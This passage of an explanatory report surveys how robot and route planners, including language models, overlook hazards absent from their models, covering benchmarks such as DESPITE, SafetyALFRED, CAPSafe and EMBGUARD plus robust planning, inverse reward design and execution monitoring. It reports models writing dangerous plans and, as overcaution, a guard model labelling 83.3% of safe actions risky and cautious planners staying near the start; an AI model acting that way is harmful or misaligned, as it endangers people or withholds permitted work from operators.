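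Better planning can also produce more harm. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp comes in a standard version and a "thinking" version, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The thinking version safely completed 56.3% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the standard version. But it also produced workable but dangerous plans for more tasks, 43.0% compared with 32.4%, because many of the standard version's dangerous plans would have failed anyway.

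### Which dangers the models missed

Long plans were harder to get right, but length had little to do with whether a model avoided danger. The number of extra actions the safe plan needed mattered more. Like the route planner at the ford, the language models tended to skip a precaution that took extra work, even though nobody had given them a quantity to minimise.

Models also struggled when the harm fell on something outside the task, such as an object next to the one the robot was moving. They missed breaches of privacy and social norms more often than physical dangers. In one task, for example, a delivery robot interrupted a church service.

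Irrelevant information made plans less safe. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 useless actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, without changing the dangers. GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its rate of safe completion fell by 22.9 percentage points. Most DESPITE tasks include much less irrelevant information. If a short description mentions a child, the child is probably relevant, but a real robot's list of facts would give no such clue.

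The selection of tasks has the opposite effect. The researchers chose the 1,044 tasks because a panel of seven models had performed poorly on them, so 28.3% is not an estimate of how often Gemini would plan something dangerous in an ordinary kitchen.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

A dangerous plan alone does not show whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately in 30 simulated kitchens with six kinds of hazard. In one scene, a robot is about to wash a butter knife in a sink that has a phone in it.

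The same model served as an inspector, reporting any hazard in the scene, and as the robot's planner, choosing the next action. The planner had to deal with the hazard before continuing with the task. The table shows average results when the model received an accurate text description of the visible objects along with the image.

| Model | Hazards recognised | Hazards dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |
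| Gemini 1.5-ER | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% |

Cost limited the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100 examples. The model recognised and dealt with every fire hazard. It recognised 76.5% of the trip hazards but dealt with only 11.8%.

Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time in scenes with no hazard, so poor planning in general does not explain the gap. When models went wrong, they mostly took another step towards the assigned goal, which suggests that the task kept the hazard from influencing their choice.

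The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between recognition and planning somewhat. To get credit as a planner, a model had to choose one particular corrective action immediately and label it as removing a hazard, so a model that planned to do so a step later failed. The recognition scores are also generous. Nearly every model reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had planted none, and a model that reports hazards everywhere will find many real ones. But models had to describe the right hazard to get credit for recognizing it, and the gaps in the table, all more than 30 points, are probably too large for scoring alone to explain.

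### Plans with a dozen hazards

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in longer plans. They first asked nine models to judge whether single actions were safe, given a description of the surroundings. Qwen3-32B did best, with 92.6% of its judgements correct.

The models then had to plan 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato. The average scene contained 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, including dirty plates, expired food and metal inside the microwave. The checker looked for hazards during the plan and afterwards, in case the robot left the stove on. Every task had at least one safe solution.

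The researchers varied how much help the models received. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with no hazard at all.

| Help in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example plans | 35.8 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 15.6 |
| Example plans that avoid hazards | 58.0 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 30.9 |
| Ordinary examples and written safety guidelines | 67.5 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 16.9 |
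| Hazard-avoiding examples and guidelines | 76.1 | 53.5 | 53.1 | 31.3 |
| The same, then a chance to revise the plan | 78.2 | 63.8 | 48.2 | 30.6 |

The guidelines summarised the hazards in the dataset, so adding them to the prompt meant the hazards were written down. Gemini's 78.2% therefore doesn't measure how well it handles hazards that nobody specified. The 35.8% in the first row comes much closer. The improvement is still encouraging for anyone who can list the hazards they face.

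Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to stay safe over a long plan. Some of that gap is just arithmetic. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions in the single-action test. If it faced 12 independent hazards and handled each with that reliability, it would get through all of them only 36% of the time:

0.918¹² ≈ 0.36

The model's plans were free of hazards in 28% of tasks with ordinary examples and 51% with the most help. Small lapses that add up could explain these rates, even if the model has no special difficulty applying its knowledge to plans.

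By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions, which by the same calculation should give hazard-free plans about 91% of the time. The actual figure was only 37% with ordinary examples and 85% with the most help. The single-action test included a general reminder about safety, so Gemini may have been able to recognise nearly all of these hazards but not checked for them until something in the prompt brought them up.

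Revising the plan did not help every model. GPT-5-mini's plans contained fewer hazards after revision, but many no longer completed the task, so its overall score fell.

### Giving the safety check to a separate model

If planning a task causes a model to overlook hazards, one remedy is to search for hazards separately. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues ran two copies of the same model, one to look for hazards and the other to plan using those findings. The average share of hazards dealt with rose for eight of the nine open models they tested this way.

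For Qwen 3 VL 32B, it rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. The average hides large changes in both directions.

| Hazard | Planner alone | With a safety judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of appliances | 0.7% | 71.1% |
| Damage to property | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Trips and falls | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Spoiled food | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| Fire | 71.2% | 43.7% |

The judge thus made the robot much worse at dealing with fire. The same model recognised 57.2% of hazards when it acted as an inspector, so it still recognised hazards more often than it dealt with them. Two other Qwen models also got significantly worse at dealing with fire. A designer who looked only at the average would miss the decline on fire.

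*SafeMind* (2025) describes a more elaborate system, built on the older model GPT-4o. Some of its tests pair a harmless instruction with a scene that makes it dangerous, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside. GPT-4o alone acted safely in 19.1% of these cases. Adding separate checks on the task, the plan and the individual actions, supported by a database of safety rules, raised this to 72.8%. The full system both avoided the hazard and completed the instruction in 59.8% of cases, compared with 18.2% for GPT-4o alone.

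The researchers drew the database's 300 rules from 300 of the benchmark's tasks. They left those tasks out of the final test, but the remaining tasks came from the same process, so the rules probably fitted them unusually well. A language model also did the scoring. The result is therefore better evidence that writing rules down helps than that a model can manage without them. In another group of tests, where the instruction stated the safety requirement, GPT-4o on its own complied 89.7% of the time.

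*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains two small models solely to check a robot's proposed actions. Each model receives an image and an action, classifies the action as risky or safe, and identifies any hazard. The training data vary one element at a time. For example, watering a plant is risky if there is a power strip beneath it, but moving the power strip is safe, and so is watering the plant once the power strip is gone.

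On 329 real photographs, the larger guard judged 54.3% of cases correctly, and the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4%. Both results are poor, since guessing would score about 50%. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the same cases, so the photographs contained enough information to judge most cases correctly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's main fault was excessive caution, as it labelled 83.3% of the safe cases risky. If 10 of every 100 proposed actions were dangerous, a guard that flagged all 10 and 83.3% of the safe ones would raise 85 flags. A flag would increase the probability that an action was dangerous only from 10% to about 12%, and an operator would soon learn to ignore the guard.

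A planner needs an accurate description of the hazard as well as a warning. When Choi and colleagues gave planners a guard's findings, the planners chose a suitable remedy 90.4% of the time if both the type of risk and the specific hazard were correct. This fell to 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong and to 28.4% when both were wrong. For example, if a guard reports a kettle on a wet sink as a slipping danger rather than an electrical one, the planner may respond by mopping the floor. Wrong descriptions could be one reason the safety judge in the kitchen experiment sometimes did harm, though nobody has tested this.

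A guard that relies on a camera also cannot detect hazards outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove behind the robot. Detecting them requires another sensor or some other form of monitoring during operation.

### From simulated kitchens to real operations

Newer models from the same companies have superseded all the commercial models in these tests, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so the percentages may be much too pessimistic about current models. However, a newer model is not necessarily a safer planner. In DESPITE, Gemini 3 Pro Preview avoided danger slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 did so far less often than GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, although Zhang and colleagues classed GPT-5.1 as a model without reasoning. Anyone relying on a current model needs to test that model at the setting they will use.

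Zhang and colleagues argue that the failure rates they measured are a lower bound for deployed systems, because a model that plans unsafely from a clear and complete description is unlikely to do better when it relies on camera images of cluttered scenes. That is reasonable for the same model working alone on equally difficult tasks, but it doesn't hold for deployed systems in general, which may have easier tasks, separate checks or a person who reviews the plan. None of these experiments included an operator.

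The household tests also don't cover every kind of omission. They supply the particular facts (there is a child near the table) and leave out the general rule (don't leave knives near children). A language model has a fair chance of supplying the rule. It might also flag that a route uses a ford after heavy rain, or that summer storms in Texas seldom stay where the forecast puts them. But it could not have inferred from general knowledge that a particular bridge in Hickory had collapsed; somebody had to enter that in the map.

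A good planner would sometimes ask for missing information, such as how much the truck weighs. DESPITE and the main CAPSafe experiments require a complete plan in one response, so they do not test whether a model would ask. DESPITE also treats each danger as certain once its conditions hold, and counts any danger as a failure. It therefore cannot test whether a model would accept a 15-minute detour to avoid a 5% chance of a flood, which is closer to the decisions that dispatchers and hauliers make. CAPSafe does grade hazards by severity, and found that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered roughly 15% of high-severity hazards on average.

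A language model may be more useful for drafting the list of hazards than for writing the plan. DESPITE offers some incidental evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the danger rules for the DESPITE tasks, and human reviewers accepted about two thirds of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. When the closely related DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had to plan without such rules, it avoided danger in only about half of the harder tasks. The two jobs are not directly comparable, but the DeepSeek models evidently had a good deal of relevant knowledge that they did not use when planning.

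A designer could therefore ask a language model what might go wrong, have reviewers check the answers, and put the accepted ones into a conventional planner, or into one that works from a specification with its possible gaps marked. Zhang and colleagues did not test systems that combine language models with formal planners, and note that these may behave differently. The reviewers would have to reject the bad suggestions and still think of hazards that the model had missed. But once the rule about knives and children is in the specification, the planner applies it to every plan, however many irrelevant facts appear alongside the mention of the child.

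## Planning methods that allow for gaps in the model

Reviewers can't always tell whether a suggested hazard is real. A haulier may suspect that a forest bridge has a weight limit but find nothing on file. An ordinary planning model either includes the limit or leaves it out, so somebody has to guess. The methods in this section avoid relying on a single guess, mostly by considering several possibilities and looking for a plan that does well in all or most of them.

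### Marking what might be missing

In the most direct method, the modeller marks the parts of the model they are unsure of. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets each action have possible preconditions and effects as well as definite ones. In the paper's example, a robot picks up light and heavy balls with a gripper. The modeller suspects that the gripper has an internal fault that would stop it lifting heavy balls, but cannot confirm this until the robot carries out the plan. The modeller therefore marks "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball.

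Each marked precondition or effect has a weight between 0 and 1, the modeller's estimate of the probability that it is real. The default is ½. Since each one is either real or not, K marks give up to 2ᴷ complete models. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the complete models in which it reaches the goal.

Suppose a driver wants to take a forest road in a 10-tonne truck. The road may require trucks to weigh less than 7.5 tonnes (weight 0.3), and it may require a gate key (weight 0.2), which the driver doesn't have. If the two marks are independent, there are four complete models.

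| Weight limit real? | Key needed? | Probability | Drive straight there | Unload first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Fails | Succeeds |
| No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Fails | Fails |
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Fails | Fails |

Driving straight there has a robustness of 0.56. If the driver first leaves part of the load at the depot, the truck will meet the limit if there is one, and robustness rises to 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.8.

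A weight of 0.3 is the estimated probability that the limit exists, not the share of trucks it stops. If the limit exists, it stops this truck every time, so a second attempt is useless. Nguyen and colleagues stress this difference between an action that the model describes incompletely and an action that fails at random.

Unloading costs time. Suppose it takes 20 minutes, fetching the key takes 40, and a failed trip wastes either 150 or 300 minutes.

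| Plan | Extra time | Robustness | Average cost if failure wastes 150 minutes | Average cost if failure wastes 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight there | 0 | 0.56 | 66 | 132 |
| Unload | 20 | 0.80 | 50 | 80 |
| Fetch the key | 40 | 0.70 | 85 | 130 |
| Do both | 60 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 |

The most robust plan is best only when failure is serious enough. Unloading saves time on average if a failed trip wastes more than about 83 minutes (20 / 0.24), and adding the key does so if it wastes more than 200. Nguyen and colleagues describe several versions of the planning problem, including one that seeks the most robust plan within a cost limit. A haulier who could spare 30 minutes would unload but not add the key.

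### What the robustness figure leaves out

Robustness treats all failures as equally bad, although turning round at a locked gate is much better than falling through a bridge. It also measures whether the plan reaches its goal, not whether anyone gets hurt. A robot that delivers a hot part to a worker has achieved its goal even if the part burns the worker. For the burn to count as a failure, the modeller has to add "the worker is unhurt" to the goal and mark delivery as an action that might make this false.

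Nguyen and colleagues also assume that an action whose preconditions are not met simply does nothing, so a later action can make up for it. In one of their small examples, the first action would achieve the goal but may need a fact that is false, and the second may achieve the goal by itself. With both weights at ½, the plan fails only if the first mark is real and the second is not:

1 − (½ × ½) = 0.75

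If the modeller raises the first weight to 0.9, robustness falls to 0.55. The assumption suits a gripper that fails to lift a ball, but a truck that breaks a bridge cannot then take another road. The modeller would have to represent the broken bridge as a possible effect of crossing.

The method of Nguyen and colleagues also simplifies by treating marks as independent. Suppose a route crosses two old bridges and the modeller gives each a 0.2 chance of having a limit that the truck exceeds. If the limits are independent, the route's robustness is 0.64. But if one engineer built both bridges to the same design, they may either both have the limit or both lack it, in which case robustness is 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues note that modellers may want to link marks in this way, but leave such links out.

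Too many marks can make a planner too cautious to be useful. If a plan left ten far-fetched preconditions unmet, each with the default weight of ½, its robustness would fall to about 0.1%. Someone still has to decide which preconditions, such as having no potato in the tailpipe, deserve a tiny weight or no mark.

The method also accounts for a threat only if someone has marked it. In the published version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues state that facts outside an action's lists neither affect the action nor change because of it. The plan that both unloads and fetches the key therefore has a robustness of 1.00 even if the forest road crosses a ford that nobody marked.

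Marking one gap in the model can lead the planner to choose a plan that depends on an unmarked gap. Suppose the quickest route crosses the doubtful bridge and a slower one crosses the ford. Before anyone marks the bridge, the planner recommends the quickest route, which has a 70% chance of working. Once the bridge is marked, that route has a robustness of 0.7, against 1.0 for the ford, so a planner that maximises robustness switches to the ford. If the ford has an unmarked 40% chance of being flooded after heavy rain, the switch reduces the actual chance of success from 70% to 60%. The planner has again optimised an incomplete measure, in this case robustness, which left out the flood risk.

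### From marks to a plan

Nguyen and colleagues convert the search for a robust plan into conformant probabilistic planning, a problem existing planners could already handle. A conformant planner looks for a fixed list of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability when the starting state is uncertain and nobody can observe anything along the way. The conversion has four steps.

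1. For each mark, add a hidden fact that records whether the mark is real. No action can change it.
2. Give each action a separate conditional effect for every combination of its marks. Picking up a ball has two marks in their example, because the ball may have to be light and the gripper may make it dirty, so the action gets four conditional effects.
3. Replace the known starting state with a set of possible ones, one for each complete model and with the same probability.
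4. Ask the planner for a plan that reaches the goal with probability at least ρ. To find the most robust plan, raise ρ and search again.

Each possible starting state in the converted problem then behaves exactly like one complete model, so a plan reaches the goal with probability at least ρ in the converted problem if and only if its robustness in the original problem is at least ρ.

The researchers tested this with a planner called Probabilistic-FF. In one set of problems, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities so that planes could exchange them. Robots from the same manufacturer shared any design flaw, and for each manufacturer there was a 0.7 probability that none of its robots could lift the containers. Adding a second robot from the same manufacturer therefore didn't improve the chance of success, but using robots from k different manufacturers gave a success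 probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

| Manufacturers available | Highest threshold the planner met | Actions in that plan | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 32 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 | 42 | 42 seconds |
| 3 | 0.6 | 50 | 108 seconds |
| 4 | 0.7 | 58 | 253 seconds |
| 5 | 0.8 | 66 | 551 seconds |

The thresholds went up in steps of 0.1, and the planner met every achievable one. But search time more than doubled with each manufacturer added, even though five manufacturers meant only 32 complete models. Some plans were also wasteful because the converted problem ignored the cost of actions. With five manufacturers and a threshold of 0.4, the planner used robots from all five, although robots from two would have reached 0.51.

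In a second set of tests, satellites took photographs with instruments whose lenses might be faulty. With five lens materials and a robustness threshold of 0.7, the planner ran out of time after 15 minutes, although a plan with a robustness of 0.7075 existed. The researchers also added marks for possible gaps at random to standard planning problems. The planner had difficulty reaching the desired robustness in the time allowed on these problems, because random gaps often leave no useful precaution to add.

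Thirty marks allow more than a billion complete models. Nguyen and colleagues prove that even calculating the robustness of a finished plan is #P-complete when all complete models are equally likely. This puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

*Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner called PISA that uses the robustness measure to guide its search. In most of the domains tested, PISA beat a leading planner for incomplete models on both plan quality and planning time. An extension, CPISA, also uses records of past successful plans, which reduces the work of writing the model.

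### Learning about a gap from people's plans

Someone has to know where a model might be wrong before they can mark those places in it. But people often know how to avoid a hazard without ever having described it to a programmer. Sharma and colleagues propose a method called domain concretization, which uses examples of what such people do.

Suppose the printer robot, whose model doesn't include temperature, watches a worker apply coolant to a part before delivering it. According to the model, applying coolant is a wasted step. If the worker doesn't waste effort, the model must be missing something.

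The method searches for changes to the model that would make the worker's plan sensible. It invents a new fact, say X, and tries adding it to the preconditions and effects of the actions. A changed model becomes a candidate if it passes these tests on every example plan:

- The plan works in the changed model.
- Every step is necessary, so that removing any one would stop the plan reaching its goal.
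- No cheaper plan reaches the same goal.

Any model that passes the third test also passes the second, but the second is quicker to check, so the program can use it to find faults early. In one candidate model for the printer, coolant makes X true and delivery requires X. The program does not link X to heat. It keeps the candidates that need the fewest new facts and changes, because an unlimited number of more complicated models would also fit the examples.

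Several candidate models usually remain. The program weights them and converts the problem into conformant probabilistic planning, much as Nguyen and colleagues do. It first looks for a plan that works in every candidate. If there isn't one, it lowers the required probability of success until it finds a plan. Some conditions may already be true at the start without the robot being able to sense them. For example, a part may have had time to cool. A plan that applies coolant to every part works either way, but uses some coolant unnecessarily.

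Sharma and colleagues tested the method on planning problems about planetary rovers and gold miners, after deleting one to three kinds of fact from the complete models. A standard planner using the incomplete models failed every test problem. Given two to six example plans, the new method solved them all, and its plans were on average no more than 1.25 actions longer than the best possible.

The perfect score is limited evidence of the program's ability because the researchers gave it enough examples in each case for the final plan to succeed on every test. They also deleted only facts that were false at the start and that some action later made true, such as a camera being calibrated. A hazard that is already there when the plan begins, like a hot part, is harder because the program must also guess where it is present. A separate simulation of packing boxes included such a hazard. The model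 left out which items were fragile, and the robot learned not to stack anything on the fragile ones.

Search time rises quickly as more kinds of fact are missing. With one kind missing, the faster versions of the method took between half a second and about three minutes. With three missing from the rover model, the program examined 1,175,000 models and needed about seven hours. That run used a version that takes the example plans one at a time. This version is usually much faster when several facts are missing, but it can discard the path to the correct model early and never return to it.

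Detecting a gap also requires an example in which someone avoided the threat by choosing a plan that the model rates as worse. In the earlier ford example, a local driver who takes the 125-minute route C in wet weather reveals a gap, because the map shows a 110-minute route. The same driver taking route B on a dry day doesn't reveal it. If both routes took 110 minutes, even a detour during a flood wouldn't reveal the gap, since the model would rate them equally. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such a gap goes undetected until a more informative example arrives.

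This limit matters less than it might seem. Optimisation mainly steers plans into threats that take extra time or resources to avoid, and a careful person's detour around those threats looks wasteful.

The method can also add hazards that don't exist. It assumes that people plan perfectly, so if a driver took route C for the scenery, the program would wrongly infer a hazard on route B. And if no driver in the examples knows about a threat, the candidate models won't include it.

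### Treating the objective as evidence

A designer's instructions can also have gaps. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function (a formula that scores each place the robot visits) for those. The robot then encounters lava, which her formula doesn't cover.

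A robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight through a hazard the formula leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted in the setting she had in mind.

1. The designer supplies the stated reward and a description of the training setting. In the simplest case the stated reward is a list of weights, one for each feature of the terrain.
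2. The program assumes that she chose weights that would make the robot behave well in that setting. If w* stands for her true weights, the probability that she states w is taken to be

   P(w | w*, training setting) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w produces there)

A larger β means more trust in the designer's ability to write good formulas. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights, given the stated ones. If a feature such as lava was absent from the training setting, its weight made no difference to behaviour there, so the stated weight is no evidence about the true one, which could be almost anything the program considered possible beforehand. The program samples possible true weights and chooses the path whose worst score across the sample is highest.

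The last step is essential. Suppose a designer writes a route planner's objective for a region where no road crosses water. Afterwards the planner has to compare route B, which crosses the ford, with route C. Suppose also that three values for the cost of crossing water remain equally likely: −40, 0 and 40 minutes. (Nothing in the training setting rules out a designer who likes water.)

| | Route B | Route C |
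|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 110 | 125 |
| Worst cost | 150 | 125 |

A planner that optimises for the average outcome still recommends B, because the three values average zero. A planner that considers the worst case recommends C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that maximising the average score is equivalent to planning with one set of average weights, which discards the uncertainty the method established.

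### Lava with and without a label

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava, and the researchers measured how often the robot entered one.

In the simplest test, lava had its own ready-made feature, whose value was zero everywhere in training. A robot using inverse reward design avoided lava better than one that optimized the stated reward as written.

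In a related test, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the new maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The stated reward used only one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. Given that ambiguity, the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

Real designers rarely have a ready-made feature for a hazard they forgot. In the harder tests, each square produced 50 numbers, like sensor readings, whose typical values depended on the terrain type. The designer never defined lava. The researchers tried two ways of writing her reward.

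- **Raw readings.** A program learned a formula that predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. Inverse reward design then worked about as well as it had with the ready-made feature, because lava produced unfamiliar readings and many formulas that fitted the training squares equally well disagreed about them.
- **Classified terrain.** A program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. All the methods did much worse. A classifier with only those three labels has to give lava one of them, and it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

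The second result is a reason for designers not to simplify sensor data too early. Once a program has given an unfamiliar reading a familiar label, later steps have less evidence that anything is unusual.

The planner did better when it took the worst case separately at each step rather than once for the whole path, because it then needed only one sampled set of weights to detect one kind of bad square. The scores also need a reference point. If it is the starting square, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using what the robot typically encountered in training worked best, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

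Lavaland is a small simulated world, and no human designer took part. Inferring the true reward also requires solving planning problems, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as a bottleneck, and they used approximations even in this small world. They also assume that a weighted sum of features can represent what the designer wants. If the robot recorded terrain as ordinary colour values, no such sum might reward the right squares.

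Caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good. It would drive around a pot of gold as well as lava. A route planner that worked this way might avoid a new bypass because its designer had never tested one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about uncertain features.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested this on 12-by-12 grids. For each map in a group, the program queried which of several reward functions produced the best behaviour, and it updated its probabilities after each answer. When new features appeared in each later group, it needed about 40 updates to reach the best possible performance. The answers came from a program that already had the true reward, so the result does not show how well people would answer the questions.

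While uncertainty remained, the cautious planners in that experiment often took very safe routes that earned little, and two of them tended to stay close to the start. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". An operator with a delivery to make would probably switch such a planner off.

Inverse reward design works only if the threat appears somewhere in the planner's data. Lava triggered caution because its readings were unfamiliar. If the map has no entry for water, the ford has the same data as any other stretch of road, and every sampled set of weights gives it an ordinary score. The method helps with a hazard that the designer forgot to score, but not with one that looks the same as safe ground in the planner's data. It would not have helped at the collapsed bridge in Hickory if the map still showed a normal road.

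### Offering several different plans

A planning aid can also give a person a real choice without representing the threat. The engineer Downey Brill argued in 1979 that optimisation models of public planning problems always leave out some important issues, so the best solution in the model may be a poor one in reality. He wanted planners to use such models to produce several good but different solutions, which people could then compare on matters the model left out.

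Brill, Chang and Hopkins published a procedure for this in 1982, with a land-use problem as the illustration. They called the general idea modelling to generate alternatives. The procedure first finds the best solution, with cost f*. It then decides how much worse an alternative may be, and solves

minimise the total use of whatever earlier solutions used, subject to cost ≤ (1 + tolerance) × f*

It repeats this second search, adding each new solution to the list of earlier ones, until it finds nothing new.

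For a route planner, "whatever earlier solutions used" could mean the roads on routes already found. Suppose a near-copy of route B uses one different side street before the same ford and takes 111 minutes, one more than B. A display of the two fastest routes would show B and its near-copy, neither of which helps a driver who knows about the flood. If the aid instead considers all routes within 15% of the fastest time (126.5 minutes) and selects the two that overlap least, it offers B and C. The driver can then choose C even though the model has no entry for water.

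The tolerance has to be large enough to cover the extra time it takes to avoid the threat. At 10%, the limit would be 121 minutes and route C would be left out. A designer who hasn't thought about floods can't calculate the right figure. A larger tolerance is more likely to include a route that avoids the threat, but it also gives the driver more poor routes to read through.

The definition of "different" matters just as much. Two routes can share no road and still cross the same flooded river at different fords. Smith and colleagues suggested offering the best route on each side of a storm, which uses some knowledge of the threat to choose which differences to show. An aid that compared routes by where they cross rivers would do the same for floods. Without that knowledge, the planner can only vary the features in its model, and every route it offers may still meet the hazard.

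Each alternative plan requires at least one more search. The search is fast on a road map but may be slow for a plan with dozens of interacting actions. Comparing the plans is a larger burden, and it falls on the operator. How well operators use the alternatives depends on how the aid displays them.

A simpler arrangement lets the person change the plan one action at a time. In *Plan or not* (2014), 19 volunteers worked with a simulated rescue robot. The volunteers had a list of doors that might be blocked, but the planner did not. In one version, the robot displayed every action it could take next and highlighted the one its planner had chosen. The volunteer then had ten seconds to choose a different action. In the other version, the robot had no planner and waited for instructions. Volunteers using that version, who were also solving puzzles, searched no more rooms than a planning robot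 did alone, so knowing about the blocked doors evidently did not make up for lacking a planner.

Generating alternatives has a great advantage over the other methods because it does not require a list of candidate threats. It works only if at least one displayed plan avoids the threat and the person choosing knows about the threat. A choice of two routes in Hickory would not have helped Philip Paxson unless he had known which one had a missing bridge.

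### Guessing what is missing, then checking

A conformant plan includes every precaution in advance because it allows for no observations. Checking first often takes less time. In the forest-road example, fetching the gate key takes 40 minutes. If a five-minute phone call would show whether the key is needed, the driver spends 5 + (0.2 × 40) = 13 minutes on average and still has the key whenever it is needed.

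*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a system that builds such checks into the plan. HUME uses a language model to guess facts missing from a household robot's model. A guess can be about where an object is (there may be a plate in the fridge), what it is like (the plate may be orange) or what an action does (pressing a button may turn on the kitchen light).

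Each guess comes with conditions the robot must meet before checking it. To find out whether there is a plate in the fridge, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open. To check the plate's colour, it must be holding the plate. The planner treats the guesses as uncertain and produces a plan that combines the task with the checks it depends on. A vision model then checks each guess against what the robot observes. If a guess is wrong, the system updates the planning model and plans again.

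With this method, a language model does much of the work that hand-written marks require of the modeller, and observations replace some unnecessary precautions. Xiao and colleagues report successful tests in simulation and on real robots. But the checks take time, and the system accepts as true any guess that has no checking condition.

Other recent systems use language models to write the planning model itself. *SPAR* (2025) generates models for flying robots from written descriptions of their actions, including descriptions that omit some preconditions or effects. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes a method by Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn in which several language models each write candidate versions of an action. The method then measures how closely each candidate matches the original description.

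A designer could use disagreements between such candidates to mark where the model may be incomplete. If three of ten versions of "drive along the forest road" included a weight limit, the designer could list the limit as a possible precondition and give it a weight of 0.3. That number would be only a starting point, since language models trained on similar text may all omit the same hazard. Selecting the candidate closest to the description could be a mistake, because a version that adds a condition missing from the description may match it less closely.

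HUME generates its guesses by comparing the instruction with the robot's current model and looking for whatever the robot still needs to complete the task. This works well for a missing plate, because the robot can't serve food on it without finding it first. But a robot can often complete a task despite a hazard. The printer robot can deliver a hot part without knowing its temperature, so the comparison doesn't lead to a guess about heat. If the instruction also required the worker to be unhurt, the same comparison might produce that guess, and the robot could check the part before picking it up.

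## Detecting an omitted threat during operation

An omission nobody anticipated may still show up once the plan is under way. If the forest road turns out to be soft, the truck slows down, and software that predicted its speed can detect the difference. Roboticists call this execution monitoring. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) defines monitoring as sensing with the intention to respond, for example by halting a stuck action, making a new plan or correcting an unsafe condition.

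Most monitors repeat the same loop:

1. The model predicts what the sensors will report after the next action.
2. The machine acts, and the monitor compares the actual report with the prediction.
3. The monitor classifies any difference as ordinary noise or as a sign that the model is missing something.
4. If something seems to be missing, the machine stops, falls back on a safe manoeuvre, asks a person or replans.

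*DiMuRe* (2026) describes a very simple comparison, in which a monitor for a robot arm measures how far the gripper and the object have each moved. If the gripper has travelled 20 centimetres and the object has not moved, the gripper isn't holding the object. Fixed rules then diagnose the fault, and the robot tries a local repair before using a language model to make a new plan.

Other monitors use a world model, a program trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), the program makes two estimates of the current state, one from memory alone and one that also uses the latest camera image. If the image changes the estimate by more than a threshold, the machine halts and an operator works out how to retrain it.

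Detecting a threat helps only if the system responds suitably. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove on. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) describes replanning as the usual response to an unexpected result, but replanning corrects only the planner's record of where things are. After a tractor has pulled the truck out of the mud, the model still doesn't include the soft ground, so the planner will recommend the same road the next day. Someone has to add the soft ground to the model, or the program has to learn it.

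### Setting the threshold

Suppose a truck's model predicts speed from engine power and slope but leaves out soft ground. On firm road, the measured speed differs from the prediction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. On soft ground, the truck is 5 km/h slower than predicted on average, with the same scatter. The monitor raises an alarm when the shortfall exceeds a threshold.

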